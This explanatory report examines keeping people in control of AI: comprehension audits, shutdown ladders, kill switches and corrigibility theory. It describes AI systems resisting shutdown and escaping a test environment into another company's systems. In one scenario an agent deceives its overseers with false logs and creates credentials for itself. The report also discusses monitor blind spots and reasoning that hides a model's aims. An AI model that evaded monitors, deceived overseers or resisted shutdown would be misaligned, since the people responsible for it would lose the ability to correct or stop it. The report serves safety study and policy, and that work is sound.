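Bodkin and colleagues think two full-time auditors could do about 22 audits in three months. Those audits would reveal a widespread loss of understanding, even if the auditors were mediocre, but would probably miss a single badly understood component. That component might be the one that matters, so auditors would also have to pick targets by risk. No company has tried the method yet. The proposed pilot would take about 150 hours of staff time, which is very little for a frontier developer, and would impose no binding restrictions.

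### Are people still reading the code?

There are no public figures on how much Anthropic's or OpenAI's staff understand, so Bodkin and colleagues looked at open-source AI projects, where anyone can see who reviewed what. They compared 2,135 code repositories in early 2024 and in the nine months to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI, and the median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code.

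People were still reviewing about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, the same share as before. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when projects are weighted by number of contributors instead of volume of changes. Among 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, the review rate fell from about half to below 30%. Bodkin and colleagues chose those accounts by volume and did not check whether they used AI.

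The number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell much more. For AI-assisted changes, it was 36% of the 2024 level for ordinary changes, and for changes where no AI was detected, it was 46% of that level.

The drop in comments relative to the amount of code may reflect the increase in code rather than carelessness. Contributors who used AI submitted about 3 times as much code as before, and it received 0.36 times as many comments for the same amount of code, which works out to about 1.1 times as many comments per contributor (3 × 0.36). The result for those with no detected AI use is also about 1.1 (2.3 × 0.46). These estimates are rough because the figures come from slightly different groups, but they suggest that reviewers were making about as many comments per contributor as in 2024 and spreading them over two or three times as much code. Cleaner code would also need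 fewer comments. The data fit a fixed supply of human attention better than a sudden loss of interest, and telling reviewers to try harder wouldn't fix a shortage of attention.

Anthropic has noticed the same problem and calls human code review a new bottleneck. If its engineers used to spend a fifth of their time on review, reading eight times as much code at the old pace would take 160% of their working week. The company has responded with an automated reviewer, which in a retrospective test would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The reviewer is useful, but it would have missed the other two thirds, and it doesn't help the engineers understand the code.

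### Could a team pass without understanding its work?

The obvious way to cheat is to cram. Short notice makes this harder, and team members have to disclose anything they learned after finishing the work. But an AI that wrote the code can also explain it very well, and a clever engineer might learn a component well enough in two or three days to pass 90 minutes of questions. Auditors could look for evidence from the time of the work. Documents are poor evidence because AI can write them. Records of the engineer's conversations with the AI are better, since they show whether anyone questioned a design before approving it, and faking months of them would take a lot of work.

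A team could also keep one member well informed while the rest approve whatever the AI produces. The rules allow this because only one person has to know each answer. It isn't really cheating, since somebody understands the work, but it is fragile. If that person leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would give the team about two months to recover knowledge of an important system, which is a long time at the current pace of AI research.

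A team could also pass honestly and still miss something dangerous, which is more worrying. Engineers who learned how a component works from the AI's explanation would give confident, consistent answers, but an AI that had hidden a flaw would presumably have left it out of the explanation. The auditors may also use AI to prepare, possibly the same model. And because nobody has to explain the inner workings of the trained model, a team could describe its training recipe perfectly without knowing what goals the model had learned from it. Bodkin and colleagues accept that audits don't make automated research safe. In their other fictional case, a team passes even though its analysis is wrong, because it can explain what it did.

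The auditors' own interests are another problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, although neither promise covers tests of human understanding. METR's time at Anthropic shows the problems with such access. Anthropic could redact what it liked, and it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR deserves credit for disclosing all of this, but an auditor with the power to halt a release would come under much more pressure. A legal requirement, with somebody other than the company choosing the auditor, would help more than better exam questions.

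### What is safe to delegate?

Anthropic's experiments suggest that people are most needed to choose the problem and the scoring rules. Once people had done this, the agents that studied weak supervisors needed almost no help. They had a score to improve, so they could try an idea, see whether the score rose and try again.

Claude did not reach that score when it suggested the next step in someone else's research. Against researchers who had taken a wrong turn, Anthropic's best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Claude still lost most of the time to researchers who were on the right track.

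It seems reasonable to let AI work on problems where people can measure success, while people choose the problems and check that the measure is still meaningful. This division may not last, because Anthropic suspects that AI will eventually learn research taste, as it has learned other skills it once failed at. Human researchers also pursue ideas that turn out to be wrong, so it would be odd to demand that a model never do so.

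### Four rules for keeping people in charge

| Rule | What an inspector would check | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off for each training run | The approval and the evidence behind it | Signing without understanding |
| Ban on closed loops | Where a person must act before a change takes effect | A person who always clicks "yes" |
| Cap on automation | AI's share of the work, or research compute | Relabelling the work |
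| Delay before new models do AI research | Records of internal use | Calling the research something else |

Human sign-off is the easiest rule to adopt, because companies already have people who approve large runs. It also adds little delay while such runs are rare. gw cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months, so a two-week review would add about 12% to a four-month run. If a company started an important week-long run every week, the same review would triple the time each one took, and managers would soon want to shorten it. The rule would also have to cover reinforcement learning, which accounts for most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. A comprehension audit would work well as a condition of sign-off.

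A ban on closed loops would forbid AI systems from designing, testing and adopting improvements to themselves with no person involved between steps. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, called for something similar in Beijing in 2024, saying that no AI should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The word "assistance" implies that people would have to help with the work as well as approve it. Small closed loops already exist in open-source projects that run on a single chip, and a ban would be very hard to enforce against those. Large ones need a frontier company's compute and are easier to find. The ban would also stop something that companies are working towards. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, wrote in July that the company was on the third step of his scale of AI adoption and "pushing toward 4",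 where the loop is fully closed and Claude starts most of the agents.

A cap on automation would be hard to enforce. If the law let AI lead no more than 30% of research tasks, a company could stay under the limit indefinitely by splitting its human tasks into smaller ones. A cap on research compute, which Lifland and colleagues have proposed, is much harder to game. In the model Tadepalli uses, a fourfold increase in AI labour would produce a gain of 2.1 times under such a cap, instead of 4 times. The cap would slow the feedback loop in AI research but wouldn't keep people informed, so it would work best as a way to give reviewers time.

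Lifland and colleagues have also proposed a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-month delay would limit researchers to models with about a third of the newest model's time horizon, or 8.5 hours instead of 27. People would have six months to study a model before it helped to design its successor. But safety researchers would have to wait too unless the rule exempted them, and an exemption would give every research team a reason to call its work safety research.

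Anthropic already restricts how outside users may apply its models to AI research. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, objects that the leading lab exempts itself. His point is strong because the loop that could escape human control, in which AI helps build better AI, runs inside the companies with the best models and the most compute, where staff use new models before the public can. A rule for customers doesn't restrict this internal work. It may also widen the company's lead, and it leaves outsiders who might have checked the company's work with weaker tools. Anthropic could fairly reply that less careful developers would misuse the same help, but that is a reason to restrict them as well as itself. A delay that also bound the developer would meet Howard's objection, though someone independent would need to see the company's internal records to enforce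 it.

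## Can a running AI system be shut down in practice?

Even a company that plans its training runs carefully may have to shut down a finished model quickly. Routine shutdowns are easy. Developers regularly retire old models, and customers who still request them get an error message. Shutdown is hard when nobody is sure which machines an agent is running on, or when a hospital can't function without it.

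Axios points out that the strongest systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. An agent also depends on passwords, cloud accounts and network connections. Each of these is a possible place to stop it, but different people control them, and many belong to other companies.

### From one session to the power grid

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls these places *intervention levels*. The *intervention owner* is whoever has technical control of a switch, and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI. At every level, the intervention owner can act narrowly or broadly. A network company can block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or everything in the building.

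The narrowest switches stop a session or an account. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells one called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, it lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account, and then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. Switches like this affect hardly anyone else and work well against a criminal misusing a commercial model, but they can't block credentials that nobody knows the agent has.

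The developer can also withdraw the whole model. Every customer then loses it at once, although the developer can usually offer them an older one. This works only on servers the developer controls, so it doesn't stop people running published weights or a stolen copy.

Internet providers and data centre operators can disconnect machines from the network. The agent may keep running, but neither it nor any other program on those machines can reach anything outside. The data centre's operator can also switch off the hardware, and Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to chip kill switches at this level. But many data centres house dozens of unrelated customers, so switching off the building to stop one customer could also take a bank and a payroll company offline. The least selective option is for the electricity company to cut power to the whole site, which sometimes cuts off the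 neighbours too.

Feldgoise and colleagues write that before ordering a shutdown, officials need to know where the incident is coming from and which is the least disruptive switch that would stop it. They also need to know who owns that switch, how to contact them and how to check that the shutdown worked. Checking can be the hardest part, because an agent that goes quiet after a shutdown may have stopped, or it may have a copy somewhere that nobody has found.

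### Six rungs, and why each might fail

Colgan and colleagues arrange the options as a ladder that ends with cutting the power, the least precise and most expensive response. (A deployer is a company that puts a model to use.)

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
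| 2 | Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has credentials or accounts nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force networks to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre operators | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
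| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Every other step on the ladder depends on somebody noticing a problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 with 40 specially designed simulated attacks in ten trials. In all ten, the monitoring caught the same 8 attacks and missed the same 20. If it had an even chance of catching each attack in each trial, it would miss a given attack all ten times only about once in a thousand. So the monitoring had particular blind spots, and running it again wouldn't have helped much, though a different kind of monitor might have.

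Colgan and colleagues explain why failures of the first five rungs wouldn't be independent. A capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or feed them false monitoring data so that they never realised anything was wrong. One successful deception could disable several rungs at once. If each rung failed a fifth of the time and the failures were independent, all five would fail together in about one in 3,000 emergencies, and the sixth would be of little concern. Shared causes of failure would make that outcome more common.

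In the main scenario, which is fairly modest, a developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its hardware, so rung 3 fails. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list of its access and rung 2 fails too. It then extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. Meanwhile, it gives the firm false logs that show nothing unusual.

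Colgan and colleagues chose an agent that is only moderately dangerous, so officials couldn't quickly disregard the legal obstacles as they might if civilisation were at stake. Cutting grid power would be an odd choice in this case, since the data centre's operator could switch off the rented servers without affecting its other customers, and a court could order it to do so if it refused. The paper similarly concludes that the courts are the realistic route when companies won't act voluntarily, and that cutting grid power is at best a weak fallback.

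The paper also has an important caveat. Some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and cutting the power is unlikely to work on an agent that can start again elsewhere before people detect it and issue an order. Put simply, a shutdown needs

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to move.

Defenders can improve both sides of this inequality. A one-terabyte file of model weights takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is too little time to convene a meeting. If the data centre limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, the same transfer takes about 22 hours. Anthropic announced similar limits in 2025. Such limits give defenders more time to stop a theft of weights, but they don't help if the same model is already running somewhere else.

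### Backup power and missing laws

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order to cut the power could fail today, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty.

Cutting the grid supply to a data centre may not shut it down, because engineers design data centres to keep running when the supply fails. According to *Dark Gigawatts*, a newsletter from the infrastructure-risk firm Occam Edge, storage inside the servers responds within milliseconds and battery units respond in under a second. Diesel generators can then run for as long as they have fuel. In the summer of 2025, a fire knocked out a substation in Virginia, and the data centres it served used backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*. To stop those sites, officials would have had to get the operators to turn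 off the generators, or block fuel deliveries and wait for the generators to run out.

Some new sites hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that would have their main power supply on site, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Several have run into trouble, and much of that capacity may be delayed. But when a small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July, it ran on diesel instead.

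Disconnecting a very large site could also endanger the grid. In July 2024, after a transmission fault in Virginia, data centres switched to backup power, which cut demand on the grid by about 1.5 gigawatts almost at once. Gottlieb calls the event a near blackout. A utility ordered to cut off a site that size would want to warn the grid operator first, which takes time.

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that American electricity rules don't anticipate having to disconnect an industrial site urgently, let alone because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but the AI could copy itself before the court ruled. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. In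 *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) argues that even who should decide is dangerously unclear.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

A company can act much faster than a court if it knows something is wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that a team at OpenAI had seen some of the agents' forbidden activity in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance, and the tests resumed.

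OpenAI has since changed its procedure, as it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which search the agent's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

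The best feature of this procedure is that it leads to a pause by default, because people who are unsure what they are looking at tend to wait for more information. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, so that an engineer working at night doesn't have to work out whether she has the authority.

Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it is compulsory during reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. For the stronger Astra models, it covers all use with tools. The wider coverage matters because OpenAI already had monitors in July, but they weren't running on the tests that went wrong. The company calculates that its current system would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be slightly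 optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

Much of the system relies on reading the model's written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including some by Anthropic, has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

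False alarms could also gradually weaken the rule. If the system paged staff 20 times a week and they cleared only 15 of the alerts in time, they would pause five runs a week, and managers would soon ask them to decide faster.

It is also unclear whether a company would pause something that earns money. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website for a book that argues against building superintelligence, says companies have explained away warning signs and kept their models online. OpenAI did stop reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Those pauses delayed research at considerable cost, but they did not take a popular product away from paying customers, which would be a harder test of a company's willingness to pause.

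OpenAI's eventual goal is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, with no 30-minute wait. Other industries have used automatic shutdowns for decades.

### Refineries and stockbrokers

A refinery has one set of controls for running the plant and a separate one for stopping it, called a *safety instrumented system*. If the pressure in a vessel goes above a set limit, sensors send a signal to a dedicated controller, which automatically closes a valve. Because the two systems are separate, a fault in the ordinary controls shouldn't disable the emergency ones. Engineers usually hold the valve open with electricity or compressed air, so if the supply fails, a spring shuts the valve and the plant stops. An operating licence on a chip is similar, in that the chip stops if it doesn't receive permission to continue.

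Engineers also test these systems regularly, since a valve that has been open for years may have jammed without anyone noticing. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ a year and the tests are T years apart, the chance that the system fails when someone needs it is roughly

P = λ × T / 2.

A valve that jams about once in 50 years (λ = 0.02 per year) will fail about 1% of the time when needed if it is tested yearly, and about 5% of the time if it is tested every five years. Nobody knows λ for cutting off a data centre, but if nobody ever rehearses the cutoff, the time without a test (T) keeps growing, and so does the chance that the cutoff will fail.

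Refineries are easier to protect than AI systems for two reasons. Engineers know which pressure is dangerous and can measure it with a gauge, whereas no instrument measures whether an agent is out of control. A refinery also doesn't try to outwit its safety system, as an AI agent might. People sometimes do, and in 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The plant shut down, apparently because the attackers had made a mistake. The controllers were nominally separate, but the attackers could reach them over a network. An AI monitor that runs on the same model and cluster as the agent it watches would be even less separate.

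Stockbrokers are a closer comparison, because trading software acts faster than people can follow. Since 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers with direct market access to have, and themselves control, systems that block orders above preset limits. Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, shows what can happen when those controls are weak.

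According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight Capital, the firm installed new trading software on its servers in July 2012, but a technician missed one of the eight. On 1 August, that server began running old code that kept sending out orders that had already been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with unintended positions of around $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

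Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted trades piled up had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. The firm had no adequate written procedure for this kind of emergency.

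At Knight, as at OpenAI in the summer, early evidence of the problem didn't prompt the people in charge to act. OpenAI's new rule deals with that, but its two half-hour limits add up to an hour, and Knight's disaster took 45 minutes. For an agent that can spend money or send commands to machinery, automatic limits would be safer than paging staff. These could cap its spending or the number of accounts it opens or machines it uses, and a person could raise the cap. Such limits would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, just as trading limits sometimes block legitimate orders, but they don't require anyone to interpret the agent's reasoning.

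### Rehearsing an emergency

Governments have had much less practice at shutdowns than refineries. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises that RAND ran over two months in 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first round of the scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin hit vehicles, robots, water and power systems across the country and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide.

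Players in every exercise wanted to shut down the affected machines but found that the government had little ability to do so. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, which to unplug first or what damage unplugging them would do. They asked for a way to switch off particular systems without shutting down everything else, which would need help from the manufacturers, some of them foreign. Some players thought the switches would have to be physically built into the machines, in case attackers had compromised the software. Others worried that putting such switches in many networked products could harm security and civil rights.

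The players also struggled to agree on a response before they knew who was attacking. They wanted to deter China from further action, perhaps around Taiwan, if it was responsible, but they needed its help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. They couldn't easily do both. A few measures, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, made sense either way and are good candidates for planning in advance.

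The exercises recorded the opinions of 50 people, in two-hour sessions, about a scenario that RAND wrote to explore loss of control. Only 17 were current or former government officials. The exercises are some evidence that experienced people would lack a plan for an attack like the one in the scenario, but they don't show how likely such an attack is.

Somani and colleagues at RAND, who found no clear threshold for an emergency response, warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They recommend clear escalation protocols and regular training exercises. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a possible starting point, a scale of five warning levels starting at zero for normal operation. A shared scale would help a company quickly tell a ministry how serious an incident is, though someone would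 still have to decide which shutdown measures each level permits.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents as emergencies, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

If an agent had spread too widely for any of these switches to stop it, only drastic measures would remain. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: shutting down the internet worldwide, setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics, and releasing specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue one. The first two would do enormous harm to the people they were supposed to protect and might not work, so they are mainly a reason to act earlier, with less drastic measures.

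### Who suffers when the AI stops?

Even a perfect off switch does little good if everyone is afraid to use it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, tells businesses that they need a plan because the shutdown powers now before Congress could disrupt their daily work.

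Ireland's health service faced a similar problem in May 2021, when it switched off its entire computer network to contain a ransomware attack. That was probably the right decision, but hospitals had to cancel appointments and work on paper. The shutdown took hours, while staff needed about four months to restore all the servers, even though the attackers handed over a decryption key within a week. Most of the disruption came from having to bring the network back safely.

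The damage from an AI shutdown would depend on what the AI does. A hospital that uses it to draft letters would write them more slowly. A hospital that uses it to decide which scans a doctor sees first could miss an urgent case, and would need someone who still knows how to sort the scans. A utility might have to run its grid more cautiously, with more power in reserve. A firm that has replaced its customer service staff with AI agents would have no one to take customers' calls.

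A second AI supplier helps only if it has spare capacity. If a company with 30% of the market shut down its models, the others would need about 43% more capacity to take on all its customers. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply. Hospitals and utilities would therefore need an agreement in advance that gives them priority over less urgent uses, such as making personal videos. A second supplier is also no use if both companies' systems have the same flaw, so the most important services still need a manual fallback.

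Backups also let officials act early, when there is usually only weak evidence. Suppose an uncontrolled agent would do $100 million of damage an hour, and switching off the system it runs on would cost customers $10 million an hour. Officials should then switch it off once they think there is a 10% chance that the alarm is real. If manual backups cut the customers' losses to $1 million an hour, a 1% chance is enough.

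Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, says that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life, which would make this preparation worthwhile even if no agent ever went rogue. But practice days slow patients' care, so it makes sense for a hospital to start with short drills in one department and include emergency care only after the easier drills have gone well.

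AI companies could help by occasionally making their services fail on purpose. Google did this with Chubby, an internal system so reliable that engineers forgot it could break and built services that couldn't run without it. If Chubby had been too reliable in a quarter, Google's engineers switched it off briefly, so that teams discovered their dependence on it while someone was ready to turn it back on.

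## Will AI systems accept being shut down?

Google's engineers could switch Chubby off whenever they liked because it was ordinary software that could not foresee or prevent a shutdown. An AI agent works towards a goal, and if it is capable enough, it may work out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching that goal and that it could act to prevent the shutdown.

### Why almost any goal is a reason to keep running

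Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sums up the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If a robot sent for coffee can foresee that someone will switch it off on the way, preventing this is a step towards getting the coffee, even if the robot has no fear of death. The same reasoning applies to curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi.

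In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to build a system without this incentive. A corrigible system, as they define it, does at least four things. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off. It doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault. And when it rewrites itself or builds other systems, it preserves people's ability to correct it. The last requirement is easy to overlook, but without it an agent could obey a stop command while helpers it had started kept working.

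Corrigibility doesn't matter for simple programs, because programmers can make them stop when someone presses a button. Most of today's agents are still nearly as easy to stop. A program on a company's servers keeps calling the model, and if an engineer stops that program, the agent stops too, regardless of what the model would have chosen. Corrigibility starts to matter when an agent could interfere with the button or talk people out of pressing it.

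Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalised for deceiving people or blocking the button would still have a reason to look for interference that the penalty didn't cover. Another option is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose the agent expects its normal work to be worth 10. If the reward for shutting down is 4, it gains up to 6 by preventing a shutdown. If the reward is 15, it gains 5 by getting people to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. It has no reason to do either only if the reward is exactly 10, and the value of its work changes all the time.

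A technique called *utility indifference* keeps the two sides equal by recalculating the reward. When someone presses the button, the agent receives the value of shutting down properly, U_S, plus a correction

f = E[U_N | button not pressed] − E[U_S | button pressed],

where U_N is the value of its normal work and E means the expected value. The agent then has no reason to spend anything on preventing a press. Unfortunately, it also has no reason to spend anything on making sure that the machines it builds obey a stop command.

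The correction also makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button. Suppose it gains 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent counts only that case, so it values the plan at 10 and would arrange its own shutdown whenever the coin landed tails. That is harmless with a coin, but an agent that couldn't reach the button might plan to do something destructive after each bad outcome so that people would press it. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements.

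Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the danger is as general as this suggests. An agent may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down also gives the agent information. If people urgently ask it to stop because it is about to cause a disaster, an agent that cares at all about the outcome should become less sure of its plan. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to mathematical results by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Those results describe what happens under most ways of rearranging an agent's values, which is not much help in predicting what one particular agent will do.

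This seems right, since developers don't choose an AI's values at random. But training teaches a model to respect people's wishes and also rewards it for finishing tasks, which an interruption can prevent. Experiments are needed to find out which lesson is stronger in a given model.

### The Off-Switch Game

Making an agent unsure what people want can give it a reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

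Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6, and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2,

and switching off is worth 0. If the person is a perfect judge, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by deferring to the person, because it learns from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person judges perfectly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the robot is.

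Real people make mistakes. If the person wrongly blocks a good action or wrongly allows a bad one at a rate e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e.

This is above zero only if e is below 6/14, or about 43%. A robot this unsure would therefore defer even to quite a poor judge, but it would switch itself off if e were any higher.

A robot has less reason to defer when it is more confident that its action is good. If the action is good with probability p, acting at once is worth 30p − 20. Once p is above two thirds, acting is better than switching off. Deferring is then better than acting only if the person's error rate is below 2(1 − p) / (2 − p).

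| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Gain over the best alternative | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

At 99% confidence, the robot would bypass anyone who was wrong more than 2% of the time, which probably includes most people who review an AI's work. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But the robot has the same incentive to bypass people when its 99% confidence is mistaken, which is when they most need to stop it.

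Designers can't simply make the robot very unsure, because it would then do its job badly, and its performance would drop more steeply the more actions it had to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfect, the robot needs some uncertainty in order not to disable its off switch, but the table shows that uncertainty isn't always enough.

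The original game also assumes that the person knows as much as the robot about the action's effects. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that even an AI helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent has read a test report showing that a strange-looking repair is safe. An engineer who hasn't seen the report would stop the repair, so the agent serves her better by not asking. Telling her about the report could solve this, but the paper shows that a limited channel for communication can make an AI defer less. This version of the game is probably more realistic, because an agent that has worked for hours through a company's files will often know things its supervisor doesn't.

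Soares and colleagues had already raised another problem with relying on uncertainty. An agent can be unsure about some things and still keep a mistake in how its programmers told it to learn. For example, an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

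The philosopher Elliott Thornley assumes that developers may fail to give an AI the right goals. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training the AI to have preferences only between possible "lives" of the same length. It may strongly prefer one two-day life to another, but it has no preference between any one-day life and any two-day life. Thornley defines preferences purely by behavior. The agent prefers an option if it reliably picks it, and has no preference if it picks at random.

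These are *incomplete preferences*, and people have them too. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the mint has chocolate chips, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley's agent is an extreme case, because no improvement to a longer life, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a shorter one. This avoids the problem with rewarding shutdown, where the two sides had to match exactly.

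Suppose an agent only cares about making paperclips, and people will probably shut it down tonight. If it lets them, it makes 1 paperclip today and has a 10% chance of still running tomorrow, when it would make 2 more. If it spends today resisting, it makes none today but has a 90% chance of making 2 tomorrow.

| | Shut down tonight | Still running tomorrow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
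| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

An ordinary agent compares the options by their average outcome, so it resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares them separately for each length of life. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at either length. In general, such an agent won't give up anything to change when it stops, and resisting shutdown nearly always means giving something up.

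Thornley discusses several exceptions. The agent might build a factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site, so people should have several buttons in different places. It might also create new agents to help it. He argues that exact copies would be as easy to shut down as the original, and that making different agents would require a training process that people could watch for.

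The most awkward exception is an agent that treats its own survival as evidence of its power. If it resisted and was still running tomorrow, it might conclude that it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Allowing shutdown would then no longer be better for both lengths of life, so the argument wouldn't rule out resistance. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because succeeding with little effort would be even better evidence of power. This is reassuring only if the off switch is well protected, since a little effort might be enough to defeat a poorly protected one.

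Thorstad's main objection is that Thornley's agents would perform worse. He describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button makes the game longer. An agent with no preference about length presses it half the time. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 100, that agent would average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would get 100. Thornley's agents can still plan ahead, for example by giving up $1 today for $3 tomorrow when neither choice affects how long they run, so they lose out only on tasks where doing well involves staying switched on.

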